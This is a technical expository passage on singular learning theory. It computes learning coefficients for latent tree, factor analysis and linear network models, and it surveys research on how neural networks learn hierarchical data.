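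Rusakov and Geiger also tried three shortcuts for guessing these values. The first counts the parameters of the simpler model that produced the data, the second subtracts the redundant parameters from the total, and the third counts the independent directions in which the distribution moves when the parameters change slightly. Each shortcut is right in one of the two singular cases and wrong in the other.

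The model can make the symptoms independent in two ways. Either each symptom is equally common in sick and healthy people, or nobody has the disease (or everybody does). If nobody is sick, the s probabilities that describe sick people have no effect, so only s + 1 parameters matter and λ is (s + 1)/2, which is 2 for three symptoms. Near the settings where some people are sick but the disease doesn't affect the symptoms, the LLC is 9/4, the sum of 3/2 for the overall frequencies of the symptoms and the familiar 3/4 for three links that all vanish. The λ of the whole model is the smaller of the two, which is why the value for independent symptoms is low. As data accumulate, a Bayesian therefore becomes more confident that the disease doesn't vary between people than that it varies without affecting the symptoms.

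These corrections can change which model a statistician should choose. Rusakov and Geiger give an example with six binary variables in which two models fit equally well. BIC penalises every parameter equally, so it selects the model with fewer parameters. But the larger model has the lower λ, so a Bayesian with enough data would prefer it.

### From one hidden cause to a tree

Evolutionary biologists need trees with many hidden nodes. The leaves are living species, the inner nodes are extinct ancestors, and each variable might record which of two forms of a gene a species has. *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) extended the naive Bayes result to binary trees in which each hidden node has three neighbours. It showed that, for a given tree, the pairs of leaves that are uncorrelated (the zeros in the leaves' covariance matrix)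 determine the free energy up to a bounded term.

*An Asymptotic Behaviour of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2011), the published version, computes λ for a tree with four leaves. One hidden node joins leaves 1 and 2, another joins leaves 3 and 4, and an edge connects the two hidden nodes. If all the leaves are correlated, λ = 11/2, half the number of parameters. If only leaves 2 and 4, which are on opposite sides of the tree, are correlated, λ = 7/2. If only leaves 3 and 4, which share a hidden node, are correlated, λ = 3. The last two cases each have a single correlated pair, and λ differs because of where that pair sits in the tree.

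The value of 3 depends on the root, the node from which the tree's probabilities are written down. Zwiernik's root is the hidden node next to leaves 1 and 2. With the root at the other hidden node, his general formula gives 13/4. Both versions describe the same family of distributions, but with different parameters, and a prior that is smooth and positive for one set of parameters is not smooth and positive for the other. So λ depends on how the model is parameterized as well as on which distributions it contains.

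### Correlations multiply along a path

Drton and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for variables that follow bell curves. The exam marks are a small example of their models. The problem with the root doesn't arise in these models because a correlation has no direction. Each leaf has a variance, and each edge has a correlation between −1 and 1. The correlation between any two nodes is the product of the edge correlations on the path between them. If every edge has a correlation of 0.6, leaves two edges apart have a correlation of 0.36, and leaves four edges apart have one of about 0.13.

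Let ω_v be the variance of leaf v in the model and ω_e the correlation on edge e. Let σ_v and ρ_vw be the true variances and correlations. Near the fibre, the divergence K lies between two positive multiples of

H(ω) = Σ_v (ω_v − σ_v)² + Σ_{v<w} ( ∏_{e between v and w} ω_e − ρ_vw )².

Constant factors affect neither λ nor m, so we can compute both from H instead of K. H depends on the tree's shape only through the list of edges on each path.

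The next step is to find which edges the true distribution needs. If two leaves are correlated, no edge on the path between them can be zero, because a single zero would make the product zero. So one keeps every edge on a path between two correlated leaves and removes the rest, along with any hidden node left without edges. The result is a forest, meaning one or more separate trees, some of which may be single leaves. The forest depends only on which correlations between leaves are zero.

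H then splits into two parts that one can treat separately. The nonzero part contains the variances and the nonzero correlations. Its parameters stay away from zero near the fibre, so one can take their logarithms, which turns products into sums and the conditions into linear equations. This part therefore behaves like a regular model and contributes half the dimension of the forest. That dimension is the number of leaves plus the number of edges, minus one for each hidden node with exactly two edges, because only the product of the correlations on those two edges has an observable effect.

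All the singular behaviour is in the zero part, which contains one term for each uncorrelated pair of leaves. The path between two such leaves may include edges that the forest keeps, but the correlations on those edges are close to fixed nonzero values, so they change the term only by a bounded factor and can be left out. The zero part then becomes a sum of squared products of the correlations on removed edges, like a²b² + a²c² + b²c² for the three exam marks.

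### The polyhedron and the formula

A geometric construction gives λ for such a sum of squared products. Each product becomes a point in a space with one coordinate per removed edge, which is 1 if the edge occurs in the product and 0 otherwise. The Newton polyhedron is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything one can reach from them by increasing coordinates. The diagonal from the origin, on which all coordinates are equal, enters the polyhedron at some point (t, …, t), and the zero part contributes 1/(2t) to λ. The multiplicity m is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the face at the point of entry.

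Two uncorrelated exam marks give one product, ab, and so one point, (1, 1). The diagonal enters the polyhedron at that corner, so t = 1, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Three uncorrelated marks give the points (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which lie on the plane where the coordinates add up to 2. The diagonal meets this plane at t = 2/3, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. Both results agree with the earlier integrations.

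The connection with volume comes from how far the correlation on each removed edge can be from zero while the loss stays below about ε. If edge e can have a correlation of up to ε^(y_e/2), with y_e ≥ 0, then the product along a path is at most √ε when the y_e on that path add up to at least 1. The box of allowed correlations has a volume proportional to ε raised to half the sum of all the y_e. The largest box has the smallest sum, and λ is half that sum. For three marks, the smallest sum comes from setting y_e = 1/2 on every edge, so each correlation can be as large as ε^(1/4) and the volume is proportional to ε^(3/4).

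The same reasoning works for larger trees. The removed edges form one or more connected pieces, each a tree whose ends belong to the forest. In a piece with L ends, set y_e = 1/2 on the edge at each end and y_e = 0 on the other edges. Any path between two ends includes two of the outer edges, so its total is 1. (If the piece is a single edge, that edge is at both ends, so y_e = 1.) The sum over the piece is L/2, which contributes L/4 to λ.

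No other choice of the y_e gives a smaller total. Drton and colleagues show that any such tree has L paths between ends that together cover every edge exactly twice. With three ends, the three possible paths do this. Larger trees can be built by repeatedly replacing an end with a fork. Each time, the two paths that stopped at that end are extended, one along each branch, and a new path joins the two new ends. The y_e along each path add up to at least 1, so the sum over all L paths is at least L. That sum counts each edge twice, so the y_e themselves add up to at least L/2.

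Combining the two parts and halving the paper's values gives the theorem:

λ = ½ · (dimension of the forest) + ¼ · Σ w(e),

where the sum runs over the removed edges and w(e) is the number of ends of edge e that belong to the forest, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The multiplicity is 1 plus the number of discarded hidden nodes that had exactly two edges in the original tree. Biologists' trees have no such nodes, so for them m = 1. The theorem assumes that the tree can represent the true distribution and that the prior is smooth, positive and bounded. One can evaluate the formula in a time proportional to the size of the tree.

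The inner edges of an unneeded piece do not appear in the formula, although every edge counts towards the number of parameters. The piece adds only a quarter for each place where it touches the forest, whether it contains a single hidden node with many neighbours or a long chain of hidden nodes with three neighbours each.

### Three leaves and four

A star with three leaves has three variances and three edge correlations. If the leaves are all independent, the forest consists of three separate leaves and has dimension 3. Each of the three removed edges touches the forest at one end, so λ = 3/2 + 3/4 = 9/4. If only leaves 1 and 2 are correlated, the forest keeps the path between them. It has three leaves, two edges and one hidden node with two edges, so its dimension is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The removed edge touches the forest at both ends, so λ = 2 + 1/2 = 5/2. If all three leaves are correlated,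 no edges are removed and λ = 6/2 = 3.

With four leaves, one can compare different hierarchies. There are three ways to divide four leaves into two pairs, and each gives a tree with two hidden nodes and nine parameters. Suppose only leaves 1 and 2 are correlated. In the tree that pairs 1 with 2, the forest has dimension 5. The removed piece is a star around the other hidden node, and it touches the forest in three places: leaf 3, leaf 4 and the hidden node between leaves 1 and 2. Hence λ = 5/2 + 3/4 = 13/4, which is also the value Drton and colleagues give.

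In the tree that pairs 1 with 3, the path from leaf 1 to leaf 2 runs through both hidden nodes. The forest still has dimension 5, since it has four leaves, three edges and two hidden nodes with two edges each. But the edges to leaves 3 and 4 are now separate pieces, each touching the forest at both ends, so λ = 5/2 + 1 = 7/2. This value and the comparison that follows are calculations from the theorem and do not appear in the paper.

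Both trees represent the true distribution exactly, so they fit equally well. Their free energies differ by (1/4) log n plus a bounded amount, in favour of the matching tree, which puts the correlated leaves together. With 10,000 observations, this term makes the matching tree ten times as probable. A factor of 100 requires 100 million observations. Geometrically, three correlations in the matching tree can each be as large as ε^(1/4), so the unneeded part has a volume of about ε^(3/4). In the other tree, two correlations must each be smaller than about √ε, so the volume is only about ε.

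This is the clearest example in which effective dimension favours a hierarchy that matches the data. However, either tree could have produced the data if some of its links were zero, so the lower λ doesn't reveal which one did. It shows only which tree can represent the observed correlation with fewer effective parameters. A still smaller model, in which leaves 1 and 2 share a hidden cause and the other leaves are independent, has λ = 5/2 and is favoured over both trees. At 10,000 observations, its advantage over the matching tree is a factor of about 1,000.

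The same calculation for other patterns of correlation shows how special this case is.

| Leaves that are correlated | λ of the tree pairing 1 with 2 | λ of the tree pairing 1 with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 13/4 | 7/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/2 | 13/4 |
| 1, 2 and 3, all with one another | 4 | 4 |
| 1 with 2, and separately 3 with 4 | 7/2 | cannot represent it |
| all four, if the tree can represent them | 9/2 | 9/2 |

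Only when a single pair is correlated do both trees fit the data and have different values of λ.

### Does the correction matter with real sample sizes?

The theory describes large n, so in practice the terms it leaves out could hide a difference of a quarter or a half in λ. Drton and colleagues tested this with the singular BIC, a criterion that Drton and Plummer had proposed in 2013. It replaces half the number of parameters with λ. This is difficult to apply because λ depends on the true forest, which is what the statistician wants to find.

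The singular BIC deals with this by averaging over the possible truths, which are the candidate forest and each smaller forest inside it. Each possible truth has its own λ and hence its own approximation to the probability of the data. The candidate's score is an average of these approximations, each weighted by the score of the forest it assumes to be true. Because the candidate's own score is one of the weights, it appears on both sides of the equation, so finding the scores requires solving a quadratic equation for each forest, starting with the one that has no edges.

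For the simulation, they took a tree with five leaves and three hidden nodes and generated data in which leaf 3 was independent of the other leaves. The remaining edges each had a correlation of 0.6, so the nonzero correlations between leaves were 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. The tree contains 34 forests, including the tree itself and the forest with no edges. They generated 100 data sets at each sample size (25, 75 and 125) and used both criteria to select one of the 34 forests for each data set.

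Ordinary BIC tended to choose forests too small to represent the true distribution, even with 125 observations, and never chose the full tree. The singular BIC chose the correct forest more often than BIC did, and with 75 observations it already chose that forest more often than any other. It occasionally chose the full tree, which was too large.

With only 25 observations, a sample correlation has a typical error of about 0.2, which is larger than the weakest true correlation, so a criterion with a heavy penalty will discard real links. By the theorem, the full tree has λ = 11/2 for these data, but BIC penalises it as if λ were 6. For the correct forest, λ and the value BIC uses are both 5. The singular BIC still penalises this forest less than BIC does, because its penalty also reflects the possibility that the true model is even simpler. For example, if all five leaves were independent,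 the correct forest would have a λ of only 7/2.

The singular criterion does not outperform BIC in every setting. BIC's penalty is never smaller than the singular criterion's, so BIC does better if the truth has no links at all and worse if the truth is the full tree. Drton and colleagues therefore also tried 50 random trees with ten or eleven leaves and a true forest of intermediate size. The singular criterion found the exact forest more often than BIC in smaller samples, while BIC did slightly better in very large ones.

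They also applied both criteria to daily temperature changes in 37 cities, using 309 observations and a search that considered only some of the possible forests. The two criteria gave nearly identical results, which mostly followed geography. The three cities in Washington State, for example, formed a group of their own. The only difference was that the singular criterion linked Barbados to the group containing the Bahamas. The correction therefore has a modest benefit, which is largest when data are scarce and the true model lies between independence and the full hierarchy.

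In all of these tests, a statistician compares separate models, each with a hierarchy specified in advance. A neural network has a single parameter space and no list of candidate trees. To apply the result to a network, one would have to show that different regions of that space correspond to different trees, which the theorem doesn't address.

### What λ leaves undetermined

Suppose that all four leaves are correlated and that the true tree pairs 1 with 2. Let a, b, c and d be the correlations on the edges to leaves 1 to 4, and let z be the correlation on the edge between the hidden nodes. Multiplying along the paths gives

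ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = abcd, and ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ = abcd·z².

The tree that pairs 1 with 3 requires instead that ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃, which is false unless z is 1 or −1. The wrong tree therefore cannot fit the data, and its disadvantage grows in proportion to n, much faster than the effect of any difference in λ. The data identify the tree through the equations that its correlations satisfy, rather than through λ.

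The learning coefficient alone cannot identify which tree produced the data, because each tree has λ = 9/2 for its own fully correlated data. With ten labelled leaves, there are about two million possible trees whose hidden nodes all have three neighbours. Each has 27 parameters, and λ = 27/2 if all the leaves are correlated. In these models, effective dimension reveals something about the hierarchy only when part of the hierarchy is missing from the data.

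Even then, λ depends on both the model and the true distribution. For the same four-leaf tree, it ranges from 3 to 9/2 according to which leaves are correlated. A value of 7/2 can mean either that the tree separates the only correlated pair or that it correctly contains two independent pairs. Measuring λ therefore cannot show how much of the degeneracy comes from the model and how much from the data.

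The formula also depends on whether a correlation is zero, but not on how strong it is. If every edge has a correlation of 0.1, leaves four edges apart have a correlation of 0.0001, and the theorem treats them the same as leaves with a correlation of 0.5. A sample of realistic size would be too small to distinguish such a weak correlation from zero. Watanabe and Amari's calculations for distributions near a singularity suggest that the learning coefficient at the singularity remains relevant in these cases until n is very large, but the tree theorem does not describe the transition.

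Some singularities do not affect λ. Shahverdi and colleagues studied singular points in the space of functions that a polynomial network can compute. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) examines those that do not come from smaller subnetworks. At some of them, separate sheets of the space cross. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's continuous symmetries. If small parameter changes move the function in d independent directions at every parameter setting that produces it, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as at a typical function. At a cusp, the number of directions falls to r < d for at least one of these settings, and λ is at most (d + r)/4, which is below d/2.

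The crossing does not affect λ, because λ depends only on the surroundings of each parameter setting. Each sheet looks ordinary by itself, and the sheets can be seen to meet only in the space of functions. λ can also drop where the space of functions has no singular point. Graziani considers a network with output b·a²·x², whose possible functions form a straight line. When the true output is zero, λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4 because many values of a and b then give the right answer. A list of values of λ is therefore an incomplete description of a model's geometry.

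### Several hidden causes at once

In a tree, only one path connects any two leaves. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, lets each hidden variable influence all the observed ones. With p observed variables and k hidden factors, the covariance matrix is

Σ = diag(ψ) + ΛΛᵀ,

where ψ lists the noise variances and Λ is a p × k table of the strength with which each factor influences each observed variable. Exact coefficients already existed for mixtures, linear networks and latent trees, but not for this very common model. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, supplied them. If r factors would be enough to produce the true distribution, and the distribution is otherwise typical, then

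λ = [ p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1) ] / 4, and m = 1.

A model with ten test scores and three factors has λ = 12.5 if the scores are independent, and 14.5, 16.5 or 18.5 if they require one, two or three factors. As with the exam marks, λ rises with the amount of hidden structure the data require, here by 2 for each factor.

With one factor and three observed variables, the model is the three-leaf star, and the formula gives 9/4 for r = 0 and 3 for r = 1, as before. When only one pair of observed variables is correlated, the distribution needs one factor, but λ is 5/2 instead of 3. This distribution is not typical, because one observed variable has no connection to the factor. The paper proves that distributions of this kind can have a lower λ than the formula predicts. The general formula therefore depends on the number of factors but may not reflect which observed variables they connect to, which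 is often what a researcher wants to know.

Even the exact distribution does not always determine that pattern. Rotating the columns of Λ into one another leaves ΛΛᵀ unchanged, so the data can show that two abilities are necessary without showing whether they are verbal and mathematical ability or two mixtures of these. A value of λ that reflects the number of hidden causes is compatible with many accounts of what those causes are.

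Exact values are rare outside such families. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ at a given point for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows with the square of the polynomial's degree. The paper suggests using exact values from small models to calibrate the sampling methods used to estimate λ in large ones. For transformers, there are no exact values to check those estimates against.

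## 2013 to 2025: networks learn hierarchical data level by level

The results on latent trees concern Bayesian inference. A separate line of research explains how networks trained by gradient descent take on the hierarchy in their data without using a prior, a posterior or a learning coefficient in the explanation. If that explanation is complete, a low effective dimension may accompany the learning of hierarchies without causing it.

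Children generally distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish, and long periods without progress can end in sudden reorganisation. Simulated networks with hidden layers go through similar stages. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli set out to explain why, using a network simple enough to solve exactly and building on equations they had first solved in 2013.

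Their network is linear. Its input x identifies an item. A matrix of weights W₁ turns x into the activities of a hidden layer, and a second matrix W₂ turns those activities into predicted features, so the prediction is W₂W₁x. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, because a single matrix could make the same predictions, but it changes the course of learning.

### Four living things

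Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *Supplementary Information*, simulated the network on a table of four items and seven features. With labels added, the pattern looks like this:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

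The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the features, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. Counting shared features gives the singular values here. Each item has three features and shares two with its sibling and one with each of the other two items. The mode that weights all four items equally has s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The mode that contrasts animals with plants has s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. One of the remaining modes contrasts canary with salmon and the other contrasts oak with rose, and each has s² = 3 − 2 = 1.

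If the weights start small and change slowly, the modes hardly interfere with one another, and one can follow each of them separately. Let c be the strength with which the first matrix transmits a mode and d the strength with which the second does. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The network's overall strength on the mode is a = cd, which should grow until it equals s. From small random weights, c and d stay roughly equal, so

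τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. Its solution is the S-shaped, or sigmoidal, curve

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε),

where ε is the strength at the start. The time it takes to come within ε of the final value s is about (τ/s) log(s/ε). Strong modes therefore finish first. The logarithm hardly differs between modes, so a mode with half the singular value takes about twice as long.

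Without a hidden layer, there is only one matrix, and the strength b of a mode with singular value s obeys τ db/dt = s − b. The mode grows in proportion to the remaining error, s − b, so the error halves every 0.69τ, whatever the value of s. With a hidden layer, each matrix receives an error signal multiplied by the other matrix, which starts close to zero. The mode therefore grows slowly at first, accelerates in proportion to s and then levels off.

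The table below gives the times for the four living things when every mode starts at a strength of 0.0001.

| What the mode captures | s | Half learned with a hidden layer | Half learned without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four items share | 2.65 | 1.92τ | 0.69τ |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.82τ | 0.69τ |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 4.61τ | 0.69τ |
| oak against rose | 1 | 4.61τ | 0.69τ |

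When the network with a hidden layer has learned half of the contrast between animals and plants, it has learned less than 3% of the contrast between canary and salmon. Its total squared error starts at 12 because the data contain twelve 1s. Learning the first mode lowers the error by 7, the second by 3 and the last two together by 2, so the error plateaus near 5 and then near 2. Smaller initial weights make the plateaus longer, and the drops between them sharper in comparison.

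Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. The first mode raises the network's prediction that a salmon flies to 0.25, because one item in four flies. The second raises it towards 0.5, because one animal in two flies. Only the mode that separates the canary from the salmon brings it back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which they are unlikely to have learned from experience. They prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such temporary mistakes.

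### From the small table to larger trees

The hierarchy in the small table was built in by hand. For a general result, Saxe and colleagues generated each feature by passing a value down a tree whose leaves are the items. The value starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small probability of changing sign at each step. If that probability is 10%, neighbouring nodes have a correlation of 0.8. Correlations multiply along a path, as in the latent tree models of the previous section.

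On a tree with two pairs of leaves, the correlation is then 0.64 between siblings and 0.41 between leaves from different pairs. The same arithmetic as before gives relative singular values of 1.57 for what all the leaves share, 0.91 for the contrast between the pairs and 0.60 for the contrasts within them. Saxe and colleagues show that the singular values fall with each level down every regular tree of this kind. Each mode below the root compares branches that leave the same node. If every node has the same number of branches, the time to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

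In this model, the hierarchy comes from the data. The hidden layer makes the network learn in stages, but the singular values determine which distinctions it learns and in what order. On data with a different structure, the same network learns that structure instead. The order depends on the strength of each distinction and only indirectly on its level in the tree. When intermediate categories are very different from one another, as birds and fish might be, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the broader distinction above it, and the network then learns the narrower distinction first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this is one reason people find names like "bird" easier to learn than "animal" or "robin".

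Noise can keep a network from learning a category at all. Suppose that in a large table of otherwise random entries, some items form a category because they tend to share some features. Saxe and colleagues find that the network learns nothing about the category below a threshold, which depends on the category's size and on how much more often its features occur inside it than outside. The threshold is low enough that in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features can be above it even if its signal is no stronger than the noise.

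The result is less informative about the inside of the network than about its predictions. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by the inverse of Q leaves the predictions unchanged, so the fibre contains many different hidden layers. The distances between items reflect the tree in some of these layers, but Q distorts them in others. All these solutions have the same loss, so the initial weights determine which one training reaches. Small initial weights keep Q close to a rotation, so training reaches a hidden layer whose distances reflect the tree.

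The layers also don't correspond to levels of the tree. In a linear network with several hidden layers, every layer represents every distinction, and later layers represent them more strongly. Adding layers slows training somewhat, but the stages remain much the same as with one hidden layer.

### Plateaus and the coefficients of linear networks

Once the network has learned the k strongest modes and little else, W₂W₁ is close to a matrix of rank k, which is one that k modes can produce. A network with only k hidden units could compute that matrix. The plateaus therefore lie near smaller networks embedded in the larger one, like the plateaus that Fukumizu and Amari found in tanh networks. The linear network has its singularities at the parameters where W₂W₁ has this kind of low rank.

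Statisticians call the linear network with one hidden layer reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005, according to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), and *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) tabulates the formula. A network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has 18 weights, so counting parameters gives a coefficient of 9, half the number of weights. The correct values for a true map of rank r are as follows.

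| Rank r of the true map | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

At rank 3, changing the nine entries of the matrix Q doesn't affect the predictions, so only nine of the 18 directions in parameter space matter and λ = 9/2. At rank 2, the two modes present fix eight directions, which contribute 4 to λ. The missing mode contributes the loss a²b² from the exam marks example, which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2, so the total is again 9/2. At lower ranks more modes are missing, and λ falls.

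A second hidden layer can lower λ even though it adds weights. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for λ in linear networks of any depth. At rank 0, with three units per hidden layer and no biases, λ falls from 3.5 with one hidden layer (18 weights) to 3 with two (27 weights).

These values don't apply to the plateaus, so they don't show that training climbs from λ = 3.5 to λ = 4.5. The formula assumes that the low-rank map is the true map, so that no parameters fit better. During training on the living things, the true map has rank 4, and each plateau is a saddle of the full loss.

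A single mode, with loss ½(s − cd)², shows the difference. If the mode is absent from the data, s = 0 and the loss is ½c²d², for which λ = 1/2 at the origin. If s is positive, the loss near the origin is about s²/2 − s·cd, which falls when c and d grow together. Every ball around the origin then contains parameters with a lower loss, so the volume law that defines the LLC doesn't apply. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues s and −s, so neither direction is flat. Training stays near the origin at first only because it starts very close to this critical point and its distance from it grows exponentially from a tiny initial value.

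Learning can proceed in stages even when the learning coefficient λ is the same at every rank. The simulation of the four living things used a network with four inputs, 16 hidden units and seven outputs. By Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, a network of that shape has λ = 14 whether the true map contains all four modes, some of them or none. A regular model with the same number of weights, 176, would have λ = 88. The network still learns the modes in order of strength, because multiplying weights together produces the stages as well as the singularities.

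### Production rules and synonyms

A linear network can only add up the separate effects of its inputs, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial task in which the correct answer depends only on how the parts of the input combine.

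The model generates data from the top down, like a simple grammar. It starts with a class label, which a production rule replaces with a short string of high-level symbols. Further rules replace each of those symbols with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the bottom level. Similarly, a portrait consists of a face and a background, the face consists of eyes and a mouth, and these are made up of edges. Each symbol has k production rules, so it can be expressed in k interchangeable ways, called synonyms. No string can come from two different symbols. The rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed for the whole data set. The network receives only the bottom-level symbols and has to recover the class from them.

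With eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms, three levels and two parts per symbol, each input is a string of eight symbols. There are about 16.8 million such strings. Networks with a single hidden layer need a training set that is a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. A convolutional network with one more layer than the hierarchy needs only about

P* ≈ C·k^D

examples, where C is the number of classes and D the number of levels. In this case that is 8 · 8³ = 4,096. A fourth level would double the length of the input and raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but P* would rise only to about 33,000. Fully connected networks with enough layers also learn the task from few examples, so an architecture shaped like the tree isn't essential.

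The formula comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Within each class, synonyms are equally common because they stand for the same higher-level symbol. Strings that are not synonyms usually differ in frequency because the random rules favour some combinations, and these differences are the signal. About k^D/(kv) sequences of choices lead to a given bottom-level string, where v is the number of symbols per level, so the string's frequency in a class differs from the average by a fraction of about 1/√(k^D/(kv)). Among P training examples, about P/(Ckv) show a particular string in a particular place and class, which gives a relative sampling error of about 1/√(P/(Ckv)). The signal equals the sampling error when P = C·k^D.

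Cagnetta and colleagues also replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activities changed, relative to the change between two unrelated inputs. This sensitivity falls from about 1 to about 0 as the training set grows past P*, and the test error falls with it. The second layer stops responding to exchanges of bottom-level synonyms, the third to exchanges one level up, and each later layer removes one more level of variation. The layers of this network match the levels of the hierarchy, unlike those of the deep linear network.

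For one simplified network, a single step of gradient descent provably gives synonyms the same weights, provided there is enough data. The gradient for each string depends on how often that string occurs in each class, so with enough data synonyms receive the same gradient. If there are 64 possible pairs of symbols but only eight symbols at the level above, the matrix of hidden weights approaches rank 8. The data produce the low rank here, and the calculation explains it without reference to degeneracy in the loss.

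Two control experiments support this account. In the first, the rules make every string equally common in every class. Even deep networks then fail to learn, and with vocabularies of more than two symbols, their error stays close to that of random guessing after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. In the second, deep networks train in the lazy regime, where weights barely move and hidden features stay as they were at the start, and they need an exponentially large training set. Efficient learning therefore requires both a hierarchy that leaves correlations gradient descent can detect and a network that is free to change its features.

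However, all levels of this classification task become learnable at about the same training set size, rather than one at a time, because the network can recover the whole tree once it has identified the lowest-level synonyms. The experiments also compare networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Saxe's stages occur during one training run on a fixed dataset.

### Rare rules and the next word

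In a real language, some expressions are far more common than others. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the probability of the j-th most common production rule at one level proportional to j^−(1+α). This resembles Zipf's law for word frequencies.

For classification, the error now declines gradually instead of dropping at the single threshold P*. The network needs more examples to learn rarer rules, and it needs every part of the input to identify the class. Once the training set is large enough for the most common rules, the error falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). If α = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data. The exponent depends only on how rare the rare rules are, while the hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before the decline begins.

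The roles are reversed when a network predicts the last symbol of a string from the ones before it. This task is closer to how language models are trained, and networks do learn it level by level as the amount of data grows. To use a distant symbol, a network has to detect its correlation with the last one, and that correlation is weaker the higher up the tree their common ancestor lies. Each further level requires about k² times as many examples. In the paper's experiments with transformers, k was 8, each level had 32 symbols, and each symbol had two parts. A further level then takes 64 times as much data and reduces the excess loss to about a quarter, so the excess loss falls roughly as P^(−1/3). Changing the frequencies of the bottom-level rules alters the details of the curve and the loss it approaches, but not this exponent.

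The data determine both the thresholds and the exponents. The paper suggests that the hierarchy of language is a leading candidate for explaining why language models improve so steadily with more data. But the trees in its model all have the same shape, whereas the trees of real sentences vary, and its grammar has no rules that depend on context. The derivation of the learning curves also assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as there is enough data to detect the rule's effect on correlations. The experiments agree with the predictions, but the theory doesn't describe how a deep network's weights change during training.

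There is also evidence that networks don't have a general bias towards hierarchies. Cagnetta and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that when a grammar and a non-hierarchical model explain the training data equally well, neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learn the grammar. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a network can succeed with few examples only by learning the hierarchy, so networks may learn it there because no alternative works.

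### Is symmetry the cause?

These accounts start from the statistics of the data, while *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model. A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input, such as exchanging two neurons in a layer or applying the matrix Q in a linear network. Some parameter settings are themselves unchanged by such an operation, as when the two exchanged neurons have identical weights.

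A network at such a symmetric setting behaves like a smaller one, and plain gradient descent cannot leave that setting. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Ziyin and colleagues propose that learning consists largely of jumps between settings with different amounts of symmetry, and that the network ends up about as complex as its target requires. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the noise from small training batches pull the network back towards symmetry.

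In one experiment, a small network was trained to imitate another network, starting from weights so small that all its neurons were nearly identical. The loss fell quickly when pairs of neurons moved apart and plateaued in between. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the result is weak evidence for it, because a network whose neurons all do nearly the same thing can hardly fit a complicated target unless they move apart, whatever causes the movement.

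A second experiment tests the cause more directly by removing the symmetry. An ordinary image classifier trained on ten classes ends up with almost the same activities for all images of a class. When Ziyin and colleagues modified the network so that exchanging neurons was no longer a symmetry, much of the variation within classes remained. The symmetry therefore affects how much detail within a class a network discards.

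Neither experiment shows where a hierarchy like that of the living things would come from. As the paper notes, parameter symmetries do not depend on the data. A linear network has the same symmetries whether it learns about animals and plants or fits a table of random numbers, and it can learn in stages in both cases, because a random table also has singular values. The symmetries explain why low-rank stopping places exist, but the data determine which modes the network learns at each stage and whether those modes form a tree. Much of the apparent disagreement with Saxe's account comes from the word "hierarchy", which here usually means a series of networks of increasing complexity.

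Symmetry may matter more for the choice between solutions that fit equally well. Ziyin and colleagues state a theorem about deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on the same targets but with differently transformed inputs. If two such networks reach a global minimum, the hidden layers of one match those of the other up to a rotation and a change of scale. The fibre also contains many solutions without this property, but training does not reach them. Small initial weights also narrow the choice in Saxe's network, so at least two mechanisms other than Bayesian preference can select a point on the fibre.

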